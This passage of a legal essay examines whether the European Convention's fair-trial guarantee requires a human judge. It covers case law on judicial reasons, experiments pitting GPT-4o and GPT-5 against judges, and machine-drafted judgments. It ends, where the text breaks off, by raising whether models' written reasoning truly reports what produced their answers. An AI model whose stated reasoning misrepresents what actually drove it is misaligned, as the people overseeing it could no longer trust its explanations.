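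Górski gives a good account of what a court owes the parties, but it is a weak basis for a permanent right to a human judge. It depends on what machines cannot do, and Górski was writing about the systems of 2023. Current models can analyse long files and connect pieces of evidence. This will not persuade someone who thinks that consideration requires understanding and that no machine understands anything, but that is a claim in the philosophy of mind, and the Court has never had to take a position on it.

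The last argument concerns accountability, and it seems the hardest of the four to answer with better technology. In *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial*, Zaradkiewicz (2026), a judge of the Polish Supreme Court, writes that judges exercise public power and therefore need at least an indirect mandate from the people. He finds it hard to imagine a machine with such a mandate, though not impossible in theory. A statute might supply one, but it could not easily make anyone answerable for a particular judgment. The developer or the ministry could take responsibility for the system only if they controlled how it decides, and judicial independence is meant to prevent that control. A human judge avoids this problem by both making the decision and answering for it.

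Some institutions already demand a right to a human judge. Farooqui quotes the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which said in 2021 that such a right "should be guaranteed at all stages of the proceedings", a request to legislators given the word "should". Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, treated the right as part of existing law in a report to the General Assembly, which says that the right to an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Neither statement binds the Court, and the word "access" in the second may allow a machine to decide first.

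### The functional reply

The strongest reply on independence comes from Górski, although he ultimately favours human judges. (Farooqui cites him for the opposite view.) Górski argues that a decision is independent if nobody interferes with it, even if it depends on the material that went into it. Human judges are also "programmed" by legal training, case-law databases, social background and prejudices. The worry that a government might tamper with an algorithm also applies to human judges, and only the technique differs. A machine might even be more transparent, because experts can inspect its dataset but not a judge's mind. Zaradkiewicz similarly concedes that the human brain is to some extent a "black box", though he does not find this reassuring.

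The comparison is sound up to a point, because if outside influences on a person's thinking destroyed independence, no judge would be independent. But developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so the gain in transparency is mostly hypothetical. Scale is a bigger difference. A prejudiced judge affects only their own cases, while whoever controls a model that every local court uses can influence all of their judgments at once. The functional reply therefore shows that a machine could in principle be independent, but that ensuring its independence would take much stricter safeguards than ensuring one person's.

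The Court reads the Convention as a living instrument, in the light of present-day conditions. Defenders of machine judges can therefore also argue that "tribunal" might come to include software, just as "family life" came to include families the drafters did not have in mind. For now, the doctrine gives more support to the view that the Convention requires a human judge, because the Court looks at what states actually do, and no European state is known to let software decide court cases without human supervision. In *Ástráðsson*, for example, the Court relied on a survey in which 19 of 40 states took the same view of judicial appointments. The Court has also used the doctrine mostly to extend protection, so a state that used it to justify taking away a human judge would be asking for something unusual.

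If a state replaced its judges entirely with software, the Court would probably find a violation today. It could do so without announcing a general right to a human judge, because it usually decides on the facts of the application. It could find that the system lacked safeguards against interference by the ministry, or that the system had not properly examined the applicant's evidence.

### Experiments that compare models with judges

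Two experiments have tested part of Górski's doubts about competence. In the first, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study, an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times.

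Where precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o always upheld it for the sympathetic defendant, while only 40 percent of the judges did. All of the judges upheld it for the unsympathetic defendant. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Law students in another study behaved much like GPT-4o. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should do the same, its decisions still showed no sympathy effect.

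The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026) used a more ordinary case. The researchers asked GPT-5 which of two American states' laws applied to a car accident. The injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000, which Kansas law capped at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not cap. The researchers varied the court, the place of the accident and which party deserved sympathy. One court had a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applied, while the other Used a looser standard that favored the state with the closest connection to the case, which the researchers took to be the parties' home state.

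In all 200 runs, GPT-5 gave the answer that the experiment defined as correct. The 61 federal judges who had decided the same case gave that answer 52 percent of the time. Sympathy did not explain why the judges departed from it, but dislike of the cap may. The judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, although the law as the experiment defined it required the cap in 46 percent.

These results weaken the claim that a machine cannot apply the law to a detailed file, but they are weaker evidence of the machine's superiority than the figures of 100 and 52 suggest. The judges had only 50 minutes. A looser standard gives judges discretion, so some of their "errors" may have been legitimate choices, as Posner and Saran acknowledge. The 200 runs of one model show only how stable that model is, so they are not comparable to decisions by 200 judges. Both experiments supplied the facts in writing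 and used American judges, so they do not show how a model would assess a witness or how European judges would have decided.

Whether the model was the better judge depends on what judges are meant to do. A 2010 Council of Europe recommendation, which the Court quotes in *Ástráðsson*, says that cases must be decided "on legal grounds only". By that standard, a judge should ignore sympathy. But applying the law often involves more than following a rule. The judge in the rent dispute has to decide how much a cold flat is worth, and neither experiment included a question like that. Models may differ widely on such questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, and Claude Opus 4.1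 did so in 3.9 percent of cases. The systems were giving advice, not deciding cases, but the study suggests that whoever chooses a court's model could also determine its decisions.

Experiments of this kind cannot establish or refute a right to a human judge, because Article 6 requires an independent tribunal and accuracy alone does not make a decision-maker independent. A minister who decided every case correctly would still not meet that requirement. Better performance matters to the argument from competence, but hardly at all to the arguments from dignity and accountability.

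### Automating the Strasbourg Court

The Court has its own backlog, and lawyers have begun to debate how much of its work software could take over. In *Automating International Human Rights Adjudication in Strasbourg and Beyond*, Fikfak and Helfer (2025) support tools that digitise documents, apply fixed criteria such as time limits when applications are registered, and group similar complaints against the same state. They reject any use of algorithms to predict whether a state has violated the Convention, and they say that decisions should never be fully automated. They accept systems that make recommendations, as long as the judges are free to accept, change or reject them. In their view, the Court should then tell the parties what type of tool it used and what it did with the recommendation.

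Some of their reasons are specific to the Strasbourg court. The Court is a last resort, its decisions are almost always final, and other countries follow them. A system that learns from old judgments will also tend to repeat them, while the Court is supposed to develop the Convention. The past cases may also be unbalanced. Early studies that tried to predict the Court's rulings used a disproportionate number of cases against Ukraine, which made them less useful for other states.

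The case against automating the Strasbourg Court does not fully apply to local courts that hear small claims, such as those of air passengers, at least if their decisions are open to appeal. Article 6 does not settle the debate about Strasbourg, because it binds the member states and not the Court. The Court's procedure already relies heavily on people who are not judges. Under Articles 24 and 27 of the Convention, a single judge, assisted by rapporteurs from the registry, can reject an application as inadmissible, and that decision is final. If software took over the rapporteurs' preparation, that judge would be the only human check on many applications.

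### Consent and a human appeal

A state might avoid the problem by asking the parties to consent to an automated decision. For example, an airline and a passenger could agree to let software decide a €250 claim, with a human judge available on appeal. People can waive many of their rights under Article 6, but the Court requires a waiver to be free and unequivocal, to come with safeguards that match its importance, and not to conflict with an important public interest.

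A waiver given under pressure can be invalid. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), a butcher paid a settlement and gave up his trial because the authorities would otherwise have closed his shop, and the Court found a violation. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), it held that a speed skater had not freely accepted arbitration because she could not compete professionally without it. A passenger who accepted an automated decision would be choosing freely if a human judge were available at the same price and within a similar time. If the human judge cost more or took two years longer, the choice would start to resemble the butcher's. A waiver in the small print of a rental contract would be doubtful for the same reason.

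The Court has been fairly willing to accept waivers in private arbitration. In *Suovaniemi v. Finland* (1999) it accepted that parties had waived their objection to an arbitrator's possible bias. It is less clear whether anyone can waive the basic qualities of a state court. In *Pfeifer and Plankl v. Austria* (1992) a defendant had agreed to be tried by two judges whom the law disqualified. The Court left open whether he could waive the disqualification at all and found that he had not validly done so, because the court's president had approached him without his lawyer. Independent courts also serve the public, which is a reason not to let two parties waive that independence by agreement. The Court has not said whether parties can waive the right to a human judge, if the Convention grants one.

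Without consent, compliance with Article 6 depends on whether an appeal can make up for the shortcomings of the first decision. The Court's basic rule, from *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983), is that a body outside the courts may decide first even if it does not meet Article 6, provided that a tribunal with full jurisdiction can then review the decision. *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984) applied this rule to administrative fines for traffic offences. The rule fairly directly implies that Article 6 would allow software to replace the administrative authority if a judge then decided the case afresh. The review must include the facts. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), a police board had fined a woman for joining a demonstration, and the later appeals did not make up for the board's failure to meet Article 6 because the higher courts could not fully re-examine what had happened.

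The rule is stricter when the first decision comes from a court. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), one of the trial judges had earlier investigated the defendant. Belgium argued that the appeal had made up for this. The Court disagreed, because a court of first instance must itself satisfy Article 6, and the appeal court had not quashed the judgment on that ground. Under *Findlay v. the United Kingdom* (1997), an appeal can almost never cure such a defect when the criminal charges are serious, since the accused is entitled to a proper tribunal from the start. Software that replaced a trial judge would therefore be much more vulnerable to challenge under Article 6 than software used in an administrative office, even if the two produced the same decision.

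In 2015 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked states to preserve access to a judicial appeal that satisfies Article 6 in online dispute resolution. That would require changing the appeal rules for small cases, which attract the most automation. In Germany, a party who has lost only a few hundred euros usually cannot appeal unless the first court grants leave. If a legislature relied on human appeals to justify machine judgments, it would have to allow appeals even by a passenger with €250 at stake, and the appeal judges would have to decide the claim afresh.

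## What reasons a court must give

A party who does not know why she lost can make little use of a right of appeal. The European Court of Human Rights' *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a judgment about jury trials, lists further purposes of the right to reasons. Reasons show the parties that the court heard them, which makes them more willing to accept the result. They also oblige judges to rely on objective arguments. The Court added that the accused and the public must be able to understand a verdict, and called this a vital safeguard against arbitrariness.

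These purposes have different requirements. An appeal court can work with any clear and complete text. The duty to give reasons disciplines the judge only if she has to find the reasons herself before she signs. The court has heard the landlord in the rent dispute only if a judge considered her objection. The landlord cannot observe whether a judge did so and has to infer it from the judgment.

### The Strasbourg cases

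In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (European Court of Human Rights, 1994), a landlord sought to evict the tenant of a Madrid bar for installing gaming machines that belonged to someone else, which the landlord called unauthorised subletting. The tenant denied this and added that the claim came too late, since the time limit was fifteen years and he had been free to offer jukeboxes, billiards and the like since 1960. The first-instance judge ruled for the tenant without discussing the time limit. The appeal court then ordered his eviction, also without mentioning the time limit.

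Spain's Constitutional Court saw no problem, because it thought the appeal court had implicitly rejected the tenant's time-limit argument by ruling on the lease. The Strasbourg Court disagreed by eight votes to one, without deciding whether the argument was correct. The tenant had raised it clearly and with evidence, and he would have kept his bar if the judges had accepted it. Silence can sometimes amount to an implied rejection, but the time limit was a separate legal question from the subletting, so nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

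The European Court of Human Rights applied the same test on the same day in *Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994). A Japanese watch company wanted a trade mark containing the word "Orient" removed from the Spanish register. The owner replied, among other things, that she held another Spanish mark with that word from 1934, while the company had registered its name in Japan only in 1951. The Spanish Supreme Court ruled for the company without mentioning the 1934 mark. According to the Spanish government, the owner could have guessed the judges' view because the Supreme Court had rejected the same argument a year earlier in another case between the same parties, but the European Court still found a violation.

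One judge dissented in both cases. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bernhardt* (1994) argues that national courts need considerable flexibility in choosing which arguments to answer, and that an international court should step in only when it is more or less obvious that they took no notice of a submission. The majority's rule is less demanding than this objection suggests, because it covers only arguments that could decide the case. The Court's summary of its case law, *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal*, says that decisive submissions need a "specific and express reply" but that courts need not answer every argument in detail. The judge in the rent dispute would have to answer the landlord's claim that nobody told her about the heating, but could ignore a complaint that the tenant is noisy.

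Spain later lost another case on this ground. According to ECHRCaseLaw's *Lack of reasoning of a tax court*, a taxpayer argued that he could not owe surcharges and interest once the courts had annulled the underlying tax debt, but he received no answer.

Appeal courts have an easier task because they can adopt the lower court's reasons. In the European Court of Human Rights' *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a nurse with a law degree sued a man for three million pesetas for helping him buy land at auction. The first judge found no proof that the nurse had done the work. The appeal court adopted that judgment's facts, and its legal grounds so far as they were consistent with its own. It added that nothing showed he had acted as counsel in the foreclosure proceedings, although he was claiming a fee only for work outside court. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined applications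 first, found a violation by 22 votes to eight. The Grand Chamber unanimously found none because the first judge had explained the decision at length, though it remarked that fuller reasons "might have been desirable". The result is lenient, since the reasons the appeal court added largely failed to address the nurse's claim.

In *Taxquet*, the Court accepted that juries need not give reasons for their verdicts, provided that other safeguards let the accused understand the result. These can include the presiding judge's directions, precise questions to the jury and a right of appeal. In an earlier French case, the jury's answers to 768 questions had been enough. Richard Taxquet was tried in Belgium with seven others for the murder of a former minister and the attempted murder of the minister's partner. The jury answered "yes" to four questions about him, and he was sentenced to twenty years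 in prison. The Court found a violation because the four questions had the same wording for every defendant, the indictment did not show which evidence counted against him, and he had no ordinary appeal.

The Court has accepted jury verdicts without reasons because of the wish to involve citizens in serious criminal trials, but it has said that professional judges must indicate their grounds with sufficient clarity. The reason for exempting juries does not apply to an opaque model, since using one does not involve citizens in justice. A court that replaced a professional judge with a model would therefore probably have the same duty to give reasons as the judge, though the Court has not ruled on this.

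Belgium had meanwhile changed its law so that the court and the jury write the main reasons for a conviction together. In Norway, judges alone gave such reasons in exceptional cases. Judge Jebens, who agreed with the judgment in *Taxquet*, doubted that reasons written with or by judges who had not joined the jury's deliberations could truly reflect what the jurors thought. That doubt is stronger for reasons worded by a machine.

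### Minimum standards in the four countries

Article 121 of the Dutch Constitution requires judgments to state their grounds, but lets parliament make exceptions. The working standard comes from *Vredo/Veenhuis*, a Supreme Court ruling of June 1993. A court must give enough insight into its line of thought to make the decision verifiable and acceptable to the parties and to third parties, including a higher court where an appeal is possible. According to *Motivering door de Nederlandse cassatierechter* (Van der Wiel, 2018), verifiability and acceptability determine what the Supreme Court demands of reasons. The Supreme Court assumed that a line of thought lies behind the decision, which nobody had reason to question in 1993.

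Spain has the strictest wording. Article 120.3 of its Constitution says that judgments shall *always* state their grounds. A party can enforce this through an *amparo* appeal, because the Constitutional Court treats reasons as part of the effective judicial protection that Article 24 guarantees. The Court's test is less strict than the text. In the trade mark case, it said that courts must answer the parties' claims but not all of their arguments. It also asks whether the reasons reveal the essential legal criteria for the decision, and whether they are arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or based on an obvious error. In both cases where Strasbourg found a violation in 1994, the Spanish courts had ruled on each claim but had not addressed an argument that could have reversed the result.

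The German Basic Law contains no express duty to give reasons. Section 313 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires a short summary of the considerations of fact and law behind a judgment, and the code allows exceptions, for example for default judgments. As a matter of constitutional law, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that decisions open to no ordinary appeal generally need no reasons. It recognises two main exceptions:

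- A court must explain itself if it departs from the clear wording of a statute, or from the highest courts' settled reading of it, and the facts of the case do not make the reason apparent.
- Under the right to be heard in Article 103, the Constitutional Court presumes that judges considered what the parties submitted. But if a judgment is silent on the core of a party's submission on a central question, the Constitutional Court infers that they ignored it, unless the point was irrelevant on the judges' view of the law or plainly unsubstantiated. It set out this rule in 1992 (BVerfGE 86, 133).

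The second exception comes close to the rule in *Ruiz Torija*. Under the German approach, the constitution also requires least in small cases. A landlord who loses €300 and has no leave to appeal must rely mainly on the procedural code for a right to reasons.

In Austria the duty to give reasons comes mainly from the procedural codes. A civil judge must state the circumstances and considerations that decided her view of the evidence. A judgment is void if it gives no reasons, contradicts itself or is too badly drafted for a higher court to review it reliably. In criminal cases, missing or obviously insufficient reasons are also a ground of nullity. The codes allow shorter written judgments where nobody appeals. Jury verdicts are an exception to the duty in Austria too, and in 1996 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint about one in *Planka v. Austria*.

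Austria's Constitutional Court also tests for arbitrariness. It quashes an administrative court's judgment if the judges ignored a party's submissions, failed to investigate a decisive point or gave reasons with no explanatory value (*Begründungswert*). The last criterion lets the court treat a page of empty prose as if it contained no reasons. The test does not directly help the landlord, whose case is in the civil courts.

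### Dismissals without an explanation

Human courts give many losing parties no reasons. *Dutch Supreme Court often gives no reasons for rejected appeals, data show* (NL Times, April 2026) reports that the court rejected 976 appeals in 2025 and gave no substantive explanation in 571 of them. The figures come from the annual report of the Supreme Court (Hoge Raad), *Jaarverslag 2025*.

| Chamber | Appeals rejected | Rejected without substantive reasons | Share |
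|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 180 | 104 | 58% |
| Criminal | 426 | 222 | 52% |
| Tax | 370 | 245 | 66% |
| Total | 976 | 571 | 59% |

The legal basis is Article 81 of the Judiciary (Organisation) Act, which lets the Supreme Court say only that the complaints cannot succeed and raise no question that matters for the unity or development of the law. The 571 do not include the 1,235 criminal and tax appeals that the court declared inadmissible under Article 80a, mostly because the complaints plainly had no chance of success.

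The criminal defence lawyer Gerard Spong told NL Times that a client who receives a ruling without reasons knows nothing and is "sent into the woods". Sjef van Swaaij, who litigates before the Supreme Court, criticised an unexplained ruling that Rabobank owed the travel company Oad nothing for withdrawing its credit. Another lawyer, Laura van Gardingen, agreed that reasons help people accept an outcome but pointed to the court's limited capacity. The court's spokesperson said that the judges assess these cases on their merits too. Not all litigants believe this, and in 2025 one complained to the court's president that the judges who had dismissed an appeal under Article 81 were guilty of fraud.

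When the Supreme Court rejects an appeal without explanation, the losing party can usually still find reasons elsewhere. A lower court has already given its own, and in civil cases an advocate general, an independent adviser to the Supreme Court, normally publishes an opinion on the appeal. In 2025 there were 284 such opinions in civil cases and 276 rulings. In tax cases the opinion is optional, and advocates general wrote only 131 for 667 rulings. Tax cases also had the highest share of unexplained rejections, so tax appellants had the least explanation available to them.

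The Dutch Council of State, the highest court in immigration cases, uses a similar power even more often. Of the 11,047 immigration judgments it gave on the merits from 2020 to 2023, 85 percent had only summary reasons, according to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Remling* (2026). The Council of State said that it always examines an appeal fully, even if the text does not show it, and that it may agree with the lower court's result on different grounds. A party who loses an appeal therefore cannot be sure that it failed for the reasons the lower court gave.

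In *Baydar v. the Netherlands* (2018), the Strasbourg Court found the Supreme Court's version of this practice compatible with Article 6. EU law is stricter. A court of last instance must refer a question of EU law to the EU Court of Justice unless the question is irrelevant, the Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is obvious. Under *Remling*, a court that relies on one of these exceptions must say specifically and concretely why it applies, even if no party asked for a referral. It may adopt the lower court's explanation only if it says so expressly and the lower court dealt with the point.

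The European Court of Human Rights had reached a similar result three months earlier in *Gondert v. Germany* (2025). Heinz-Günter Gondert, a former law firm partner, had lost at least £552,000 in pension payments under a rule that disadvantaged older partners. He asked Germany's Federal Court of Justice to refer four questions on age discrimination to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The German court refused him leave to appeal and said in general terms that it had no duty to refer, without saying which exception to that duty applied. The Federal Constitutional Court then declined his complaint without giving reasons. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation and awarded him €3,000, plus €2,000 for costs.

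These rulings could directly affect air passenger claims, because a German local court whose judgment cannot be appealed probably counts as a court of last instance under the duty to refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. If an airline raised an open question about the EU regulation, the judge would have to refer it or explain why not.

However, Peter Hilpold argues in Verfassungsblog's *When National Courts Say No* (2026) that courts can easily produce such an explanation by citing the three exceptions, while no robust mechanism exists to check whether they applied them correctly. He fears that *Gondert* will lead to "better-worded refusals". He also criticises the judgment for not addressing how having to give reasons disciplines judges, a purpose the Court had recognised in *Taxquet*.

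### What a fluent text can satisfy

In this case law, courts mainly ask whether the judgment answers the decisive arguments and whether a reader can follow it. They do not ask how much time the judge spent on it. Salinas Mendoza observes that the Strasbourg court also does not generally check whether the reasons are correct.

A language model that has the file and the result can therefore produce a text that appears to meet the duty. It can list and answer each of the landlord's objections. It might do this more reliably than an overworked judge, and a drafting system would probably have caught the failure to address the time limit in *Ruiz Torija*. Such a text could be more useful than García Ruiz's appeal judgment to a party who wants to understand the outcome or an appeal court that has to review it.

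The duty does place some limits on what the reasons can say, and a machine-written text could breach them. In *Bochan v. Ukraine (No. 2)* (2015), the Strasbourg court found the Ukrainian Supreme Court's reasoning "grossly arbitrary" because it had seriously misrepresented an earlier Strasbourg judgment in the same dispute. Reasons that rest on an invented precedent might also be found arbitrary. Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* counts the duty to state reasons among the constraints on AI in courts and warns that language models can produce false statements that read fluently and plausibly. But the threshold for arbitrariness is high. If the model cited a real judgment and slightly overstated what it decided, the Strasbourg court would most likely treat this as an ordinary mistake of law, which it leaves to the national courts.

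The larger difficulty is that these tests treat the text as evidence of what the judges did. When a person writes that the landlord's objection fails because the tenant sent an email on 3 January, that person must have looked at the objection and the email. This is why the Court could treat silence as a warning sign in *Ruiz Torija*, and why the German Constitutional Court can infer from a gap in the reasons that nobody considered the point. But a model can answer an objection that no judge has read. Even with an express answer, the landlord is then as unsure whether a judge considered her objection as she would once have been with silence, but she has less reason to suspect a problem and no obvious ground for complaint.

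The Dutch dismissals show how this could matter in practice. A supreme court short of time could have a model write two pages of reasons for each of the 571 rejections, giving its critics the explanations they ask for. This would be a clear gain if the judges had worked out those grounds and checked the text. If they had agreed only that the appeal should fail, using the standard formula would be more honest, because the court would not be claiming to show how they reached their decision. Under *Vredo/Veenhuis*, a court must give insight into its line of thought, which it cannot do by publishing a different one. Readers could not tell the two cases apart from the text alone, so a rule about what the reasons must contain cannot settle whose reasons they have to be.

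## Whether reasons drafted by a machine are the court's own

The closest ruling on who must supply a court's reasons is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia* (2017). There, judges wrote reasons for a colleague, so the case offers only an analogy for software. But it raised nearly the same question as machine drafting does, which is whether good written reasons can satisfy Article 6 if the judge who decided the case did not provide them.

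Two Slovenian men stood trial separately for taking trees from other people's forests. A single professional judge heard both cases and questioned the witnesses. In the summer of 2007 she convicted both men and gave them suspended prison sentences of six and seven months. She announced the verdicts orally. Both men said they would appeal, which obliged her to write her grounds, normally within thirty days. She retired without doing so, and the court lost the files. In 2010 two other judges, who had attended neither trial, wrote the grounds from reconstructed files.

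The Slovenian appeal court found these grounds clear and reasonable. The Supreme Court saw no unfairness either. In its view, only the verdict affects a defendant's rights, and the grounds exist so that a higher court can review the verdict. It added that unconvincing grounds would improve a defendant's chances on appeal.

The Strasbourg Court unanimously disagreed. Grounds also guard against arbitrary decisions, because a judge knows she will have to justify the result, and they can reveal any bias. They could do neither here, since the trial judge had never recorded what persuaded her and her replacements wrote the grounds without her input. Once she had retired, only a retrial could have repaired the defect. The Court awarded each man €5,000 for distress.

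### How far the Slovenian case reaches

The Court also had other grounds for its decision. The trial judge had watched the witnesses and the defendants, and her view of their credibility must have been important to the verdicts. Her retirement was foreseeable, the cases were simple, and the delay was extreme. A later court could therefore confine the ruling to criminal trials with live witnesses and not apply it to claims decided on paper, such as an air passenger's, where the judge has no impression of a witness to record.

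The passage about arbitrariness is harder to read narrowly, because it applies to any judge who has to justify a decision. A judge who signs a machine's reasons without reading them is in much the same position as the Slovenian judge, and arguably a worse one, since two qualified colleagues had at least studied the file in the Slovenian case. If she enters her own grounds as keywords and checks the resulting text, the reasons contain her input and the ruling is probably no obstacle.

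The difficult case is again the judge who enters only "10 percent", then reads the draft and agrees with it. Unlike the Slovenian judge, she has seen the text and could have changed it. But she reached her decision knowing that software would find the grounds, so she had less cause to test her view before settling on it. She still has some incentive to be careful, because she has to sign the judgment and it may be overturned, but the Court has not said how much incentive is enough.

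*Iancu v. Romania* (2021), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, shows that a judge need not write the reasons herself. Romania's High Court had upheld a woman's conviction for aiding and abetting fraud. The presiding judge retired just after the deliberations, an assistant judge drafted the reasons, and the High Court's president signed in the retired judge's place. The European Court unanimously found no violation. Romanian law provided for the arrangement, and the assistant judge had taken part in the hearings and deliberations before drafting the reasons on the bench's behalf. In a similar case, *Dragnea v. Romania*, two judges had retired before an assistant judge's draft was final, and the European Court declared the application inadmissible.

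Unlike the Slovenian drafter, the Romanian one was in the room when the judges settled their grounds. A language model does not attend deliberations, so its draft can be based on the judge's grounds only if she enters them. On this reading, a short note of her reasons would connect the draft to her decision, but a percentage alone would not. This is an inference from two cases about human drafters, and the Court may draw the line elsewhere.

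### Standard forms and borrowed text

Courts reused text long before they had language models. The Spanish position appears in *STC 215/2007, de 8 de octubre de 2007* (2007), a judgment of the Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional). A prisoner in Algeciras had spent ten days on a "hygiene strike", during which he fouled the corridor outside his cell. The prison punished him with seven weekends of isolation and 25 days without walks or communal recreation. He appealed to the judge who supervises prisons, saying that he had received no legal advice during the disciplinary proceedings, that the prison had refused him access to the evidence, and that nobody had directly ordered him to clean the corridor.

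The judge gave two answers, either of which would have fitted almost any prisoner's appeal. He first stated, in a single sentence, that the facts were proven, the prison had classified them correctly and the penalty was proportionate. When the prisoner complained that this explained nothing, the judge replied that the prisoner had raised nothing new.

The Constitutional Court found a violation because the stock phrases left some of his arguments unanswered, at least two of which concerned fundamental rights. It did not object to the judge's use of stock phrases in itself, since identical requests may receive identical answers and a repeated reason is still a reason. The same chamber had already found a violation in the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 363/2006, de 18 de diciembre de 2006* (2007), where courts in Zaragoza had used stereotyped decisions to reject a prisoner's complaint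 about medical services. In a labour case with a pre-printed legal section, the Tribunal Constitucional warned that a "model" judgment can miss what is peculiar to a dispute, but it did not find that this had happened.

Under the Spanish test, the text must therefore fit the case, but where it came from matters little. The old forms failed because they were the same for everyone. Language models are well suited to passing the test because they can work the prisoner's name, dates and objections into every paragraph.

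Austria's Constitutional Court asked for more in its decision E3235/2016, VfGH (2017), which concerned an Iraqi professional soldier who said he had deserted and would face prison if he returned. The asylum authority had information that Iraq punishes deserters with up to three years in prison, and those who flee abroad with up to five, but it presented this as contradicting his account. It doubted his military papers, saying that anyone can buy such documents. It also wrote that he had left his "home country Syria".

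The soldier appealed to the Federal Administrative Court. The court reprinted the authority's assessment of the evidence and its legal reasoning, said it agreed with them entirely, and added general passages made of text blocks. It dismissed the reference to Syria as a negligible slip and called the appeal unsubstantiated without explaining why.

The Constitutional Court set the judgment aside as arbitrary. It held that a court may reprint an authority's reasons, but that the reprint alone does not adequately explain the court's own decision. The administrative court had checked only whether the authority's decision was plausible, when it should have checked whether the decision was lawful. In the new proceedings, it would have to give its own reasons for not believing that the man had deserted. The VfGH (2019) later found that very terse, formulaic reasons have no explanatory value if they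 do not assess the particular evidence.

These rulings protect independent judicial review of an authority's decision, which is pointless if the court copies the authority. A machine's proposal is not an official decision under review, so the Austrian rule does not apply to it directly, but the contrast between checking plausibility and deciding still describes the danger. Like the Federal Administrative Court, a judge who asks only whether a fluent draft sounds right has checked its plausibility without deciding the case.

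Austrian law lets one body adopt another's reasons. A headnote of the Supreme Court, OGH (2001), describes this as making the reasons one's own and so identifying with them. The later decisions it lists include one from 2021 about a disciplinary council that adopted a criminal court's assessment of the evidence after finding it comprehensible and conclusive.

In Germany the issue arises when judges copy prosecutors' reasons. The Basic Law generally requires a judge to authorise the search of a home, and the prosecutor's application often contains a text that the judge can sign unchanged. In decision 2 BvR 200/14, the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) found it acceptable for a judge to copy the prosecutor's reasons word for word. The prosecutor had written them for the individual case, and the court allows such copying unless there are concrete signs that the judge failed to examine the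 application independently. In decision 2 BvR 2718/10, the BVerfG said that the judge must examine the application from every relevant angle and decide on her own responsibility, and that she alone determines how long that takes.

Under the German rule, the test is the judge's work rather than the text, but she is presumed to have done that work. This presumption is generous even when a prosecutor wrote the draft, because a judge who signs it without thinking leaves the same document as one who spent an hour on the file.

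In German criminal appeals, a court's reasons can even be those in the prosecutor's brief. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) can dismiss an appeal on points of law without a hearing if the judges unanimously consider it obviously unfounded. It did so in case 2 StR 168/12 in August 2012 without giving reasons, and the convicted man complained that the judges had not heard him. The BGH answered that its order implied the reasons, which were those that the Federal Prosecutor General had correctly set out in April and that the man's reply in May had not refuted.

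The BVerfG (2014) considers dismissing appeals without a hearing or reasons compatible in principle with the constitution and the Convention. The 2013 essay *Beschlussverwerfung durch den BGH* quotes the criminal lawyer Kühne, who called the procedure an "appeal guillotine" and wrote that the BGH had used it for over 70 percent of appeals for about twenty years. Critics say it allows arbitrary decisions (Barton 2014, *Schonung der Ressourcen der Justiz oder effektiver Rechtsschutz*). Its defenders reply that the prosecution must first submit a reasoned application, that the defendant is heard, and that the judges must be unanimous.

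Two of these safeguards are missing when a judge borrows from a machine. A prosecutor signs her application and can face questions about it, and the defendant can challenge her arguments before the court adopts them. In the rent dispute, the landlord would normally see the machine's reasoning for the first time in the judgment, under the judge's signature. The German cases show that borrowed reasons can become a court's own, but they give less support to borrowing from a source no party has seen.

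### Justifying a result and reporting how it came about

"Reasons" can mean a justification, which shows that a result follows from the law and the proven facts, or an explanation, which here means a report of what actually led the judge to the result. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge discovers a result from how she justifies it, and argued that a judge can reach a result by hunch and still justify it perfectly well.

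Suppose the judge in the rent dispute dislikes landlords and would have preferred a reduction of 20 percent, but settles on 10 because she wants to finish quickly. She writes in her judgment that the kitchen and bathroom stayed warm and that courts usually allow about 10 percent in such cases. If both statements are true, they justify the reduction well, but they give a false explanation of why she chose it.

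An appeal court mainly needs the justification, which it can test against the file. The case law on unanswered arguments is also mostly about justification. In *Cerovšek*, however, the Court wanted the reasons that had persuaded the trial judge, which are closer to an explanation, and said that reasons can reveal bias. A justification that somebody else supplies can reveal her bias only by accident.

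Computer scientists use "explanation" in yet another way. Explainable AI techniques show which parts of the input influenced a model's output. Herrmann and Breitinger (2026), in *KI in der Rechtsprüfung*, argue that most of these techniques offer only technical transparency. A legal reason has to show how the facts fit the steps of a legal test, which a list of influential words does not do. They cite research in which accurate models responded partly to irrelevant features, such as the name of the lower court. In other research they cite, systems predicted outcomes with scores above 90 percent but missed central steps of the legal analysis.

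Much of the research reviewed used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how well a current system can follow a legal test. The difference between explaining an outcome and justifying it does not depend on the model's age. If the name of the lower court affected the outcome, a technical explanation that reveals this is accurate but gives no legal justification. A legal argument that omits the court's name may justify the outcome, but it does not explain how the model reached it.

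### Whether models report what moved them

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tested whether this text at least explains the model's own proposal, as a court might hope it does.

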